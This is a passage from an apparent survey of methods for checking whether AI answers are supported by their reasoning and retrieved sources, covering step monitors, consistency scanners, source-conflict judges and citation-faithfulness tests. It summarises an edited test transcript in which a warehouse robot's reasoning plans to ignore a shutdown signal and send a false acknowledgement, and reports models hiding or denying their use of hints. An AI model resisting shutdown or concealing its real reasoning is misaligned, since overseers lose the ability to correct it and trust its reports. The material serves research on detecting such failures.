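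Qwen with worked examples scored 0.27, the highest of the six. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, scored only 0.08, although its answers were more accurate: its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 39.3, compared with 36.0 for Qwen with examples. Shao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves answers without teaching agents to base their reasoning on evidence.

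The labelling rule probably explains part of the low scores. All six agents scored below 0.2 on planning steps, and a plan that states no facts automatically gets a 0. On synthesis steps, where the label is most informative, Search-R1 scored 0.63. Its overall score was only 0.08, so most of its steps must have been plans or assessments.

One example in the paper has the same problem. Asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, an agent retrieved a passage naming the comedian Jack Dee as the winner. It then wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant and find out who won, searched again, and answered "Jack Dee". The quoted thoughts are needless plans that contain no invented facts about the show, yet Shao and colleagues present the example as a correct answer with completely ungrounded reasoning. A score meant to detect unsafe reasoning would work better if it left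 out steps that make no factual statement.

The trained agents answered too soon less often. Shao and colleagues counted how often an agent answered without ever having found good evidence, which was 63.1% of traces for untrained Qwen and 35.3% for the trained agents. Waiting appears to be worthwhile, since the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they didn't. However, this links accuracy to what an agent retrieved, not to whether its reasoning steps had support.

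Zhou and colleagues check the links between the tagged blocks in Search-R1's traces: whether each thought follows from the retrieved text, each query from the thought before it, and the answer from the reasoning. They found considerable room for improvement. Their training method, VERITAS, rewards sound links as well as correct answers. It made the traces more faithful to the retrieved text, while accuracy stayed about the same. So at least some of the gap between accuracy and support comes from what the training rewards.

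### Correct answers with incomplete evidence

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct answer comes with correct evidence. They gave models whole PDF documents, averaging 51 pages, and asked questions about them. For each question, the model had to list the relevant pages, mark the relevant regions on them, state the facts it found there and give an answer. Thirteen annotators had prepared the correct pages, regions, facts and answers for 1,124 questions.

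GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, gave 468 correct answers. Its evidence for them broke down as follows.

| Evidence behind the correct answer | Share |
|---|---|
| **Complete:** pages, regions and facts all correct | 29.06% |
| **Partly reliable** | 51.92% |
| – only the regions incomplete | 28.42% |
| – only the facts incomplete | 9.62% |
| – regions and facts both incomplete | 13.89% |
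| **Unreliable:** pages, regions and facts all incomplete | 19.02% |

No other model in the study had a higher share of complete evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers (591), but only 14.04% of them had complete evidence.

The most common fault in GPT-5.4's correct answers was marking the wrong part of the right page while still stating the facts correctly, so these figures don't mean that 71% of those answers rested on invented facts. Counting these cases with the complete ones, 57.5% of its correct answers had the right pages and the right facts. The same total for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 58.0%, so the two models differ mainly in how well they mark regions. The "unreliable" group may also include answers that left out only one of several necessary pages, since missing a page almost always made the regions and facts incomplete too.

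Even by the more generous count, about four in ten of GPT-5.4's correct answers lacked a page or a fact they needed, which checking only the answers would not have revealed.

Feng and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, a wrong answer despite correct evidence, by giving four models the correct pages, regions and facts and leaving them only the final answer to work out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.0% of questions correctly, and Ministral3-8B, a much smaller model, answered 78.6%. In a separate review of nearly 200 errors, the most common causes at this last stage were misunderstanding the question and faulty reasoning or arithmetic.

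### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

A checker can look for this last kind of failure without using the sources at all, by asking whether the answer follows from the trace. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner that does this for transcripts of AI safety tests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and looks for six kinds of inconsistency:

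- The trace never engages with the question.
- The trace argues in incompatible directions.
- The trace is incoherent.
- The trace reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another.
- The trace raises considerations that the answer ignores.
- The trace is too thin to have produced the answer.

The fifth kind would cover the kidney warning that appears in the trace and is missing from the answer.

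Santano tested the scanner on 60 real transcripts, some of them edited to introduce a known inconsistency. Overall precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71. Recall was 0.75 for answers that reversed the trace's conclusion and 0.62 for answers that ignored something the trace had raised. The scanner correctly labelled none of the five traces that argued in incompatible directions. Overall recall fell to 0.39 when DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced Claude as the judge.

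The scanner then processed unedited transcripts from three models. It flagged 0% to 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. Most flags were for missing or very thin reasoning, often on multiple-choice questions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an answer contradicts its trace.

An answer can be inconsistent with its reasoning trace and still be safe. In one edited transcript, a warehouse robot receives a shutdown signal. In its trace, the robot decides to ignore the signal and perhaps send a false acknowledgement, but in its answer it accepts the shutdown. The scanner is supposed to flag this, although the answer is safer than the reasoning. If the robot had carried out its plan to deceive its operators, the transcript would have counted as consistent. An invented dose that appears in both the trace and the answer would pass for the same reason.

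### Stopping at the first bad step

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a monitor that checks a trace while the model is still writing it. After each step, a second language model reads the question and all the steps so far, and decides whether the newest step is sound. If the step is unsound, the monitor stops the model. The monitor is instructed to judge only definite statements, not guesses ("Maybe X is true") or open questions.

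The monitor looks for six kinds of bad step. The examples below apply them to the drug question.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | "The user wants to know how to store the two drugs." |
| Logical fallacy | "A general guide lists the combination as safe, so it is safe for every patient." |
| Calculation error | "Half of 600 mg is 200 mg." |
| Reasoning loop | The model rereads passage 1 and reaches the same conclusion again and again. |
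| Goal deviation | The model drifts into the history of drug B and never returns to the question. |
| Premature conclusion | "Yes", with no reasoning before it. |

Three annotators marked the first bad step in 2,429 flawed traces. Some of the flaws were natural errors in logic, arithmetic and code problems. Others came from deliberate attacks, such as planting a wrong answer in the prompt. On a sample of 600 of these traces, the monitor correctly identified the first bad step 92% of the time. The best existing method, a model trained to score steps in mathematical solutions, did so 74% of the time. The monitor was least accurate on logical fallacies, at 77%.

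The monitor rarely raised false alarms, wrongly stopping 2.07% of correct traces in one set of problems and 5.75% in another. These results are for Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, and they depended heavily on the list of categories. Without the list, the model found the right step only 59% of the time. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did almost as well without the list (89%) as with it (90%).

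Another possible advantage of checking steps as they appear is that a correct final answer can't make the monitor more lenient towards the reasoning, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. A judge that reads a finished transcript could be biased in this way, and one simple precaution is to hide the answer while the judge labels the steps.

Wang and colleagues use "reasoning safety" to mean that the reasoning is sound, and they explicitly leave out sound reasoning that leads to harmful content. Their monitor compares each step with the question and the earlier steps, but not with retrieved documents. None of the six categories is specifically for invented facts, so we can infer little from the 92% about whether the monitor would catch the halved dose. Adding the retrieved passages to its input and a seventh category for unsupported facts would make it more like a source check, but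 that version would need to be tested separately.

### Answering again from the retrieved text

Another approach discards the reasoning and keeps the evidence. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), an agent reads up to six paragraphs, one at a time, and keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs. When it finishes, the same model gets a fresh prompt containing only the question and the full text of every paragraph the agent read. This prompt omits the agent's notes and answer, so mistakes in them can't carry over directly.

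In one example, an agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The retrieved text identified Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as her sister. Under one existing method, in which the agent retries after a wrong answer, the agent read this text in all five attempts and gave his mother as his aunt every time. A fresh call with the same facts gave the correct answer, Mary.

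Diehl and Lim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. Each question needed facts from more than one paragraph. Their method raised F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) by 8 to 33 points compared with an agent that simply read and answered. Some of this gain may come from the notes, which helped their agent choose what to read, or from the simpler agent's more frequent formatting failures.

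In a test where the agents had to search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, Diehl and Lim made a more direct comparison between the agent's own answer and the fresh answer from the same run. The fresh answer scored 21.2 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points higher for Haiku 4.5. Both answers were based on the same evidence, which suggests that the agents' earlier reasoning, or the way they had to submit their answers, lowered their scores.

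With this method, between 18% and 37% of all answers, depending on the model and the question set, still failed to match the reference answer even though the agent had read every necessary paragraph. Some of these may have been correct answers in different words. Starting again also can't supply missing evidence. If the search never found passage 2, a new answer to the drug question would still lack the kidney warning.

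Diehl and Lim use the fresh answer to replace the old one, not to flag bad reasoning. Comparing the two answers might detect it, since a disagreement would suggest that something in the trace changed the outcome. The comparison would miss any error that the model makes both times.

### How long traces hide the signal

Reasoning traces don't always make errors easier to detect. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested detectors that read a model's hidden states, the internal numbers described in the last section. They ran the detectors on the same Qwen3-8B answers with and without the reasoning trace in the model's input. Including the trace had mixed effects and sometimes made wrong answers harder to detect. The researchers suggest that differences in wording and style between traces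 obscure the signs of a wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) argue that irrelevant steps, and steps that a later step repeats, make detection harder. They found that the end of the answer attends less to these steps than to informative ones. They used this pattern to train a small network that identifies uninformative steps, removed those steps from new traces, and ran existing detectors on the remaining steps.

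For Qwen3-8B, a trained probe's AUROC rose from 0.804 to 0.864 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and from 0.778 to 0.829 on questions that required several facts. Removing steps at random lowered the TruthfulQA result to 0.746, so shortening the trace does not by itself improve detection. In another test on TruthfulQA, detection was best with about 70% of the steps removed.

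Zhang and colleagues keep the whole trace but look for signs that the answer is unstable. During training, they add small random changes to the model's hidden state at the end of the trace, have it write a new answer from there, and record whether the new answer agrees with the original. A small network learns from these pairs to make stable and unstable answers easier to tell apart. Adding this network raised the same kind of probe's score on TruthfulQA from 0.787 to 0.837.

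In both studies, "bad" means that another language model judged the final answer wrong. The results therefore show that a trace can contain useful information about accuracy, if a detector can separate it from the noise, but neither study tested how well the same methods would find unsupported steps.

Filtering could remove the step that matters most for safety. If the trace mentions the kidney warning once and the rest of the trace doesn't account for it, attention from the answer to that step may be low, so the filter could discard it as irrelevant. A check for missed warnings would have to run on the full trace.

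The earlier problem of combining scores is also worse for long traces. If one of 50 factual steps contains an invented dose and the other 49 are fully supported, the average support score is still 0.98.

### When the trace isn't the process behind the answer

All of these methods judge what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. Santano reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in a question and checked whether the model admitted using it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the traces revealed fewer than 20% of the cases in which models had used the hint. Walden and Wanner later found that models deny relying on hints even when asked directly.

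This can cause a step checker to pass unsafe outputs or flag safe ones. A post-rationalised trace might quote passage 1 accurately, so the checker would find support for every step. Another trace might contain an invented dose that had no effect on the answer, so the checker would flag an output that is safe to use.

Sometimes the checker gets only a summary of the reasoning instead of the original trace. Santano received only a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, and OpenAI's interface also provides only a summary for GPT-5.4. A summary can leave out an unsupported step or make careful reasoning look thin. The scanner flagged inconsistency most often in Gemini's summaries (26%), mostly because the reasoning was too thin to have produced the answer.

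## Tests with sources that contradict each other

If the assistant tells the patient with kidney disease "Yes, you can take them together" and cites passage 1, a support checker passes the answer. If the checker processes only cited documents, it misses passage 2, the newer warning for kidney patients. Even if it processes every retrieved document, it may pass the answer, because many checkers count a claim as supported if any document supports it.

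In an example from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), documents contradict four of a response's six claims. Each of the six also has at least one supporting document, so under this rule FActScore, a claim-by-claim metric, gives the response a perfect 1.0. To catch the contradictions, a checker has to compare each claim with every retrieved document, cited or not, and keep the results separate. Such conflicts are fairly common. The paper cites earlier work in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of general-knowledge questions.

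### How a conflict check works

A full check has four steps:

1. Find statements on the same topic, either by pairing passages with each other or by looking up each of the answer's claims in every passage.
2. Decide whether the statements conflict.
3. Check whether the answer reports the conflict.
4. Judge whether the answer gives each source the right weight.

For the drug question, the first step should pair passages 1 and 2 and ignore passage 3, which is about storage. The second step is harder because passage 2 adds an exception but doesn't contradict the claim that most people can combine the drugs, so a judge could reasonably call the two passages compatible. But the answer is a plain "yes" with no exception, so passage 2 does conflict with it. This is one reason to start from the answer's claims.

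Liu and colleagues do this. A language model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and a claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Their first score is the share of claims with conflicting evidence. Their second is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

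The plain "yes" makes one claim, which one document supports and the other contradicts, so it scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. If the checker treats the better answer, "Usually yes, but a newer warning advises against it for people with kidney disease", as a single claim, both documents support it and it scores 0 on both measures. If the checker splits the answer into two claims, it may score worse. Liu and colleagues note that wording such as "A reports X; B reports Y" can raise the score even when the whole text is balanced.

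The test of the labelling used 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.90. The test covers only the first two steps, since the judge decided whether the documents disagreed about a given claim, not whether an answer had hidden the disagreement. About half of the examples come from datasets built by planting false statements, which may be easier to spot than natural disagreements.

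The alternative is to compare passages with each other. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a judge that does this as documents enter the collection. On pairs from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the judge's F1 was 81.2%. It wrongly flagged 11.3% of pairs in which the evidence supported the claim and 30.7% of those in which the evidence was inconclusive. In longer passages, where a contradiction was buried among five consistent claims, the judge found it about as often as when it was isolated (84.3% compared with 85.3%), but more false alarms lowered precision from 92.1% to 81.9%.

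### SCEPTER's rule

Most conflict checks leave the decision to a language model. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, use an explicit rule instead. Their system, SCEPTER, searches the medical literature for studies relevant to a patient's case and drafts recommendations. A language model extracts claims from the abstracts and gives each one a relation type, such as "increases", "decreases", "no effect" or "associated with". The system then scores how similar two claims are in wording, from 0 to 1, using TF-IDF, a method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. It flags claims *a* and *b* as contradictory when

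0.5 ≤ similarity(*a*, *b*) < 0.8, and *a* and *b* have opposed relation types.

"Increases" and "decreases" are opposites, and "no effect" is the opposite of any type that asserts an effect or an association. The rule treats claims that score below 0.5 as being about different things and claims that score 0.8 or above as duplicates.

Because of the upper limit, SCEPTER can miss the most obvious contradictions. In an invented example, one paper claims "Daily caffeine increases anxiety among university students who sleep badly" and another claims the same with "decreases" in place of "increases". Nine of the ten words match, so the similarity is 0.9 with plain word counts and would probably be close to that with TF-IDF. SCEPTER would merge the claims as duplicates, keep the one with the higher quality score and list the other paper as a supporting source, even though it found the opposite.

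The rule would probably miss the drug example too. "The combination is safe" and "Avoid drug B with drug A in renal impairment" have few words in common, and neither fits a relation type like "increases". It also misses disagreements about size, because a study that finds a 5% rise in risk and one that finds a 50% rise both have the type "increases". The rule can also flag studies that found opposite effects in different groups of patients, although both may be right.

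Bâra and Oprea ran SCEPTER on 150 student mental-health cases and found an average of six contradictory pairs per case. Five psychologists rated the presentation of contradictions 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness, but their ratings don't measure how many real contradictions the rule caught. The number of pairs depends on which papers the system retrieves. In one case, a stricter relevance threshold cut the papers from 78 to 46 and raised the contradictory pairs from one to eight, since the remaining papers were closer in topic.

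### Answering through a contradiction

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that models rarely reported conflicts between sources when they answered, which is a reason to check for conflicts separately. It contains 253 examples collected from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged. Each has a question and two passages that give different answers. Neither passage is more trustworthy than the other, so a correct response has to give both answers and make clear that they conflict.

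People graded five models' responses to 48 of the questions. Between 2% and 10% of the responses were fully correct, depending on the model. Models typically followed one passage and disregarded the other. Instructing them to consider contradictory information raised the share of fully correct responses from 10.4% to 43.8% for Llama-3-70B, but only from 6.3% to 10.4% for GPT-4.

Some contradictions require reasoning to detect. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* sinking, while the other reports that 1,959 people were aboard and 1,195 died. A reader has to subtract to notice that the figures disagree. Even with the instruction, Llama-3-70B got only 17.6% of such questions right, compared with 60.0% when the conflict was explicit. A rule based on wording, like SCEPTER's, can't do the subtraction.

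Models did better when their only task was to find contradictions, and GPT-4 found and explained about 88% of them. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the contradictions, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up contradictions for the rest. At those rates, if 10 of every 100 pairs contained a contradiction, GPT-4 would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 50 of the other 90, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

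Newer models raised far fewer false alarms in a study of US tax cases. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) created 108 contradictory cases by inserting a sentence that contradicted a stated fact, such as a statement that a couple files jointly in a case where they file separately. The models had to return the tax due, or nothing if the facts didn't determine it.

The four models that were accurate on ordinary cases mostly ignored the contradiction. They returned the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time and abstained at most 15% of the time. When asked in a separate call only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in 0% to 5.5% of the ordinary cases.

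The four models noticed some kinds of contradiction more often than others. They flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts about joint or separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of conflicts about the number of dependents. Conflicts about dependents are often not strict contradictions, because a child counts as a dependent only after passing certain tests. Similarly, the kidney warning limits a general statement but does not strictly contradict it.

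The gap between answering and checking may be smaller in ordinary use, where a model can give an amount and also mention the problem. The models tested could return only a number or nothing. The contradictions were also in the facts of the case, not between retrieved documents. Still, both studies suggest running the conflict check as a separate call instead of relying on the model to raise conflicts while it answers. Yu and colleagues found, however, that noticing a conflict does not always lead to safe advice.

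### A decision tree for cited answers

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combines all four steps in one procedure. A language model judge receives the question, the answer with its citations, and every retrieved document with its date and authority rating. The judge works through up to six layers and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed them all.

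| Layer | What the answer needs in order to pass | Label if it fails | Trained judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | A main claim cites a real document on the right topic | 1 | 0.863 |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited documents support the claim | 2 | 0.965 |
| 3. Independence | The support comes from at least two separate origins | 3 | 0.888 |
| 4. Conflict | The sources agree, or the answer acknowledges that they don't | 4 | 0.847 |
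| 5. If the sources agree | The answer keeps the limits and conditions in the sources | 5 | 0.709 |
| 5. If the sources conflict | The answer identifies which source takes which position | 5 | 0.982 |
| 6. Weighing (only if the sources conflict) | The answer weighs authority, date and internal consistency, or explains why it can't decide | 6 | 0.924 |

An origin is where the evidence first came from. Two news sites that reprint the same press release share an origin, but two reporters who each interviewed witnesses do not.

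The conflict layer has three possible verdicts: consistent, conflict identified and conflict missed. Only substantive disagreements count as conflicts, such as a direct contradiction on a central fact, clearly different key figures or opposing conclusions. Extra detail and different wording don't count. If the answer merges conflicting sources into a single conclusion without acknowledging the conflict, the verdict is "conflict missed" and the evaluation ends with label 4.

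Zhao and colleagues built a test for judges from questions that users had asked Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. They rewrote the answers, and added documents where necessary, so that each example should take one of nine routes through the tree. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 1,718 of the 1,856 examples on the intended route. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then independently judged the full route for these examples, and human experts made the final selection. The experts removed 332 examples because they disagreed with the models' verdicts and 226 because almost every system got them right. Of the remaining 1,160 examples, 692 have the agreement of both models and 468 have the agreement of only one.

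The trained judge in the table is Qwen3-4B, a small model. It assigned exactly the right label to 83.9% of the examples, up from 38.3% before training. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is about 80 times larger, reached 86.6% without special training.

The F1 of 0.847 at the conflict layer is an average over the three verdicts, so it doesn't measure what share of conflicts the judge caught. It also covers only examples that should reach that layer. A larger trained judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.856, compared with 0.753 when it was trained only to imitate another model's judgements.

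The drug example shows a problem with using these labels to detect harm. The plain "yes" cites only passage 1, so it fails the layer that requires several sources and gets label 2. The judge therefore never checks for a conflict. A careful answer that quotes only the kidney warning would also get label 2. A safety check based on this tree would have to run the conflict layer on every answer.

Even then, the judge might decide that passage 2 only adds an exception and that the sources are consistent. In that case, the unconditional "yes" should fail layer 5 for dropping a condition, but the trained judge did worst on that layer.

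### Correct answers with dependent or conflicting sources

Zhao and colleagues also applied the tree to 256 unedited answers from Yuanbao, all of which had passed Tencent's check of the final answer.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with the same origin | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict missed | 32 | 12.5% |
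| Conflict acknowledged but not attributed to sources | 16 | 6.3% |
| Conditions in the sources lost or distorted | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources badly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

The most common failure was to cite several pages that all come from one original source. A support checker rates such an answer as fully supported, and the citations look like independent confirmation to a reader. If five websites had copied an old prescribing guide, they would outnumber the newer kidney warning without adding any evidence.

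A shared origin isn't in itself a sign of harm. Four hospital websites might all repeat a regulator's warning, and that warning might be the best evidence available. An answer based on those pages could be safe, but it could not honestly be scored above 3.

The 12.5% figure for missed conflicts is probably too low, because the judge never checked the 112 answers that failed an earlier layer for conflicts. Of the 144 answers that reached the conflict layer, 54 had conflicting sources. Of those 54, 32 (59%) didn't mention the conflict, and only 5 passed every layer. The sample is small, comes from one service and is mainly in Chinese.

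### The cost of constructed examples

The audit also shows why researchers construct test cases. Only two of the 256 answers failed at the weighing layer, far too few to test a judge. An answer has to pass four layers and have conflicting sources before the judge considers how it attributes the conflict, and most answers don't meet these conditions. In a separate set of answers from Qwen3-8B, Zhao and colleagues got 2,636 training examples for the citation layer and only 72 for the attribution of conflicts. Judges they trained on these natural answers were 12.6 to 20.2 percentage points less accurate on the benchmark than judges trained on constructed ones.

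Constructed examples are less realistic, however, and a judge can learn to recognise planted documents instead of detecting the conflict. In an early version, the planted documents had tidy dates, no leftover web clutter and fewer than 900 Chinese characters. A simple rule using these three features found 90.5% of them and never flagged a real document. Since the planted documents often created the conflict, a judge that spotted them could often have guessed that the sources disagreed without comparing their contents.

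Zhao and colleagues then matched each planted document's formatting to that of the documents around it and inserted it at a random position. They also added the same number of documents to every set, usually two, using irrelevant ones where necessary, so that the number of additions was not a clue. After these changes, the simple rule found no planted documents. They also removed a similar clue from the answers, the emphatic language used in about 81% of the early examples of bad weighing. A judge could have learned to detect that language instead of the bad weighing.

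These controls cover only the clues the researchers thought to look for, and others may remain. The answers are still rewrites designed to fail in a particular way, and the experts removed examples whose verdicts they disputed. The mix also differs from real use, since bad weighing accounts for 16% of the benchmark but 0.8% of the audited answers. The trained judge's 83.9% is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary answers.

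### When setting a source aside is correct

A good answer can sometimes leave out a disagreement between sources, for example if passage 1 came from a withdrawn edition of the prescribing guide. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a scheme with five types of relationship between sources, and Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 736 questions around it in *From Evidence to Judgment*. The examples below are invented.

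| Type | Share of benchmark | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 28.7% | Two guides give the same dose | Give the dose |
| Complementary | 30.0% | One passage covers healthy adults and another covers kidney patients | Combine them and keep both conditions |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 14.8% | Two current guidelines disagree about the combination | Report both positions |
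| Outdated | 21.5% | An old edition allows the combination and the current one forbids it | Follow the current edition |
| Misinformation | 5.0% | A seller's website promotes drug B as a cure for kidney disease | Reject the claim |

The researchers chose this mix to cover all five types, so the shares don't show how common each type is in practice. Passage 1 is outdated if the new warning replaced the guide's advice, and passages 1 and 2 are complementary if it didn't, but the plain "yes" is wrong in both cases.

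In the first screening of the benchmark, reviewers chose the same type of conflict 94.8% of the time. They agreed less on whether an answer responded suitably to that type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. A panel of three language model judges agreed with people even less on this question, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.78 on whether the sources supported a claim. A detector that relies on such a panel will therefore be much less dependable at judging how an answer handles a conflict than at judging support.

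Mishra and colleagues also trained four models to write a structured trace before answering, in which the model assesses each document and chooses one of the five types. This could help a checker, which can compare the type named in the trace with what the answer does. The models mainly benefited by getting better at recognising when the documents were insufficient to answer. Giving the trained models the correct type raised the score for suitable responses by only 0.013 on average.

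The decision tree handles outdated sources less well. Its weighing layer rewards an answer that prefers a newer or more authoritative source and explains why. But the conflict layer comes first, so an answer that doesn't mention the conflict would probably get label 4 ("conflict missed") even if it follows the right source. Some answers with that label will therefore be safe.

A system also has to recognize that a source is outdated before it can set it aside. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compares search models that open web pages with those that answer from the short snippets in search results. Answers were out of date in 6.4% of cases where the model read only snippets and 1.3% of cases where it cited a page it had opened. Differences between the models or the questions could explain part of the gap. A conflict check that reads only snippets could have the same weakness, since snippets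 may omit a date or an exception.

Fixed rules for weighing sources can fail too. SCEPTER multiplies a claim's quality score by 1.0 if it comes from a meta-analysis, 0.35 if it comes from a case report and 0.25 if it is expert opinion. This is usually sensible, but the first sign of a rare side effect may be a handful of case reports, and the weighting could rank them below a large older study whose researchers never looked for that effect.

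Following the majority is also risky, because Liu and colleagues treat all documents as equally reliable. In one of their tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. They then told the model about the conflicts in its sources and had it answer again. Several documents wrongly stated that chewing gum was illegal, and the model switched to that answer. Such reversals were uncommon: where the method detected a conflict, the feedback made 1.6% to 3.9% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model, and corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong ones.

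## Experiments that alter the sources to see whether the answer depends on them

A conflict check can show that passages 1 and 2 disagree about the two drugs, but not which passage the answer came from or whether the model answered from memory. To find out, researchers change the sources, run the model again and compare the outputs.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

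1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Citation correctness scores cover only the second condition. As in the Berlin example, a citation can meet it even if the model answered from memory, and the output then looks identical to a faithful one.

The definition leads to testable predictions. If researchers change the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the fact from somewhere else. If they add irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

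*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some evidence about how post-rationalisation happens inside a model. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each simple question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to add a citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark a name as one that also appears in the document. Activity at the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that a model can add a citation by matching names, in parallel with working out the answer. They studied the mechanism in only one fairly small model.

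### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the prediction about irrelevant text on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real user questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered passage for those words. The words alone state no fact, so the researchers treated such a citation as a sign of post-rationalisation.

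The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the original answer hadn't cited. The often-quoted figure of "up to 57%" comes from the latter result, which was measured in 2024 on one model and covers only the reruns in which the model repeated the original statement, about two-thirds of all reruns.

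In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan published a controlled version of the test, using the much smaller model Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

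A model might also cite the altered passage without the planted words, so they subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them.

The main version of the test inserts the words into a retrieved passage that the original answer didn't cite for that claim. Here the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input and the model, which always chooses its most likely next word, reproduces the original answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The table also gives the rates for three agents that other researchers trained from the same model.

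| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In another version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and here the control made a large difference. When the scorer counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, depending on the dataset. But the control rate was 100%, because the researchers selected only passages that the answer already cited, so planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. When the scorer counted only citations for the copied claim, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had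 also counted only citations for the copied claim, so citations for other sentences don't explain their high rates.

Khan and Bhuyan summarise their result as one unfaithful citation in seven (14%) on Wikipedia questions, although the QAMPARI rate is closer to one in eleven. These rates do not quite measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the test shows that four added words can move a citation, not that the original citation was wrong. The model may well have used the passage about Ledger the first time.

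Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation for some of the moves. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

### Training for correct answers

The three agents in the table learned to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also made the agents' citations more faithful. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the original model's attributable rate from the agent's. Each rate is itself the difference between the planted and control runs. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the result is 12.8 − 14.0 = −1.2 points, which means that the agent's citations moved less often than the original model's.

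The differences in the 12 comparisons ranged from −1.6 to +4.3 points, and 11 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, based on confidence intervals computed by resampling whole questions. The exception was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's citations moved 3.0 points more often than the original model's.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, which would have halved the rate on Natural Questions. The results therefore make a very large improvement unlikely, but the study could have missed an improvement of two or three points. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches, so the comparison may not reflect how they cite in normal use.

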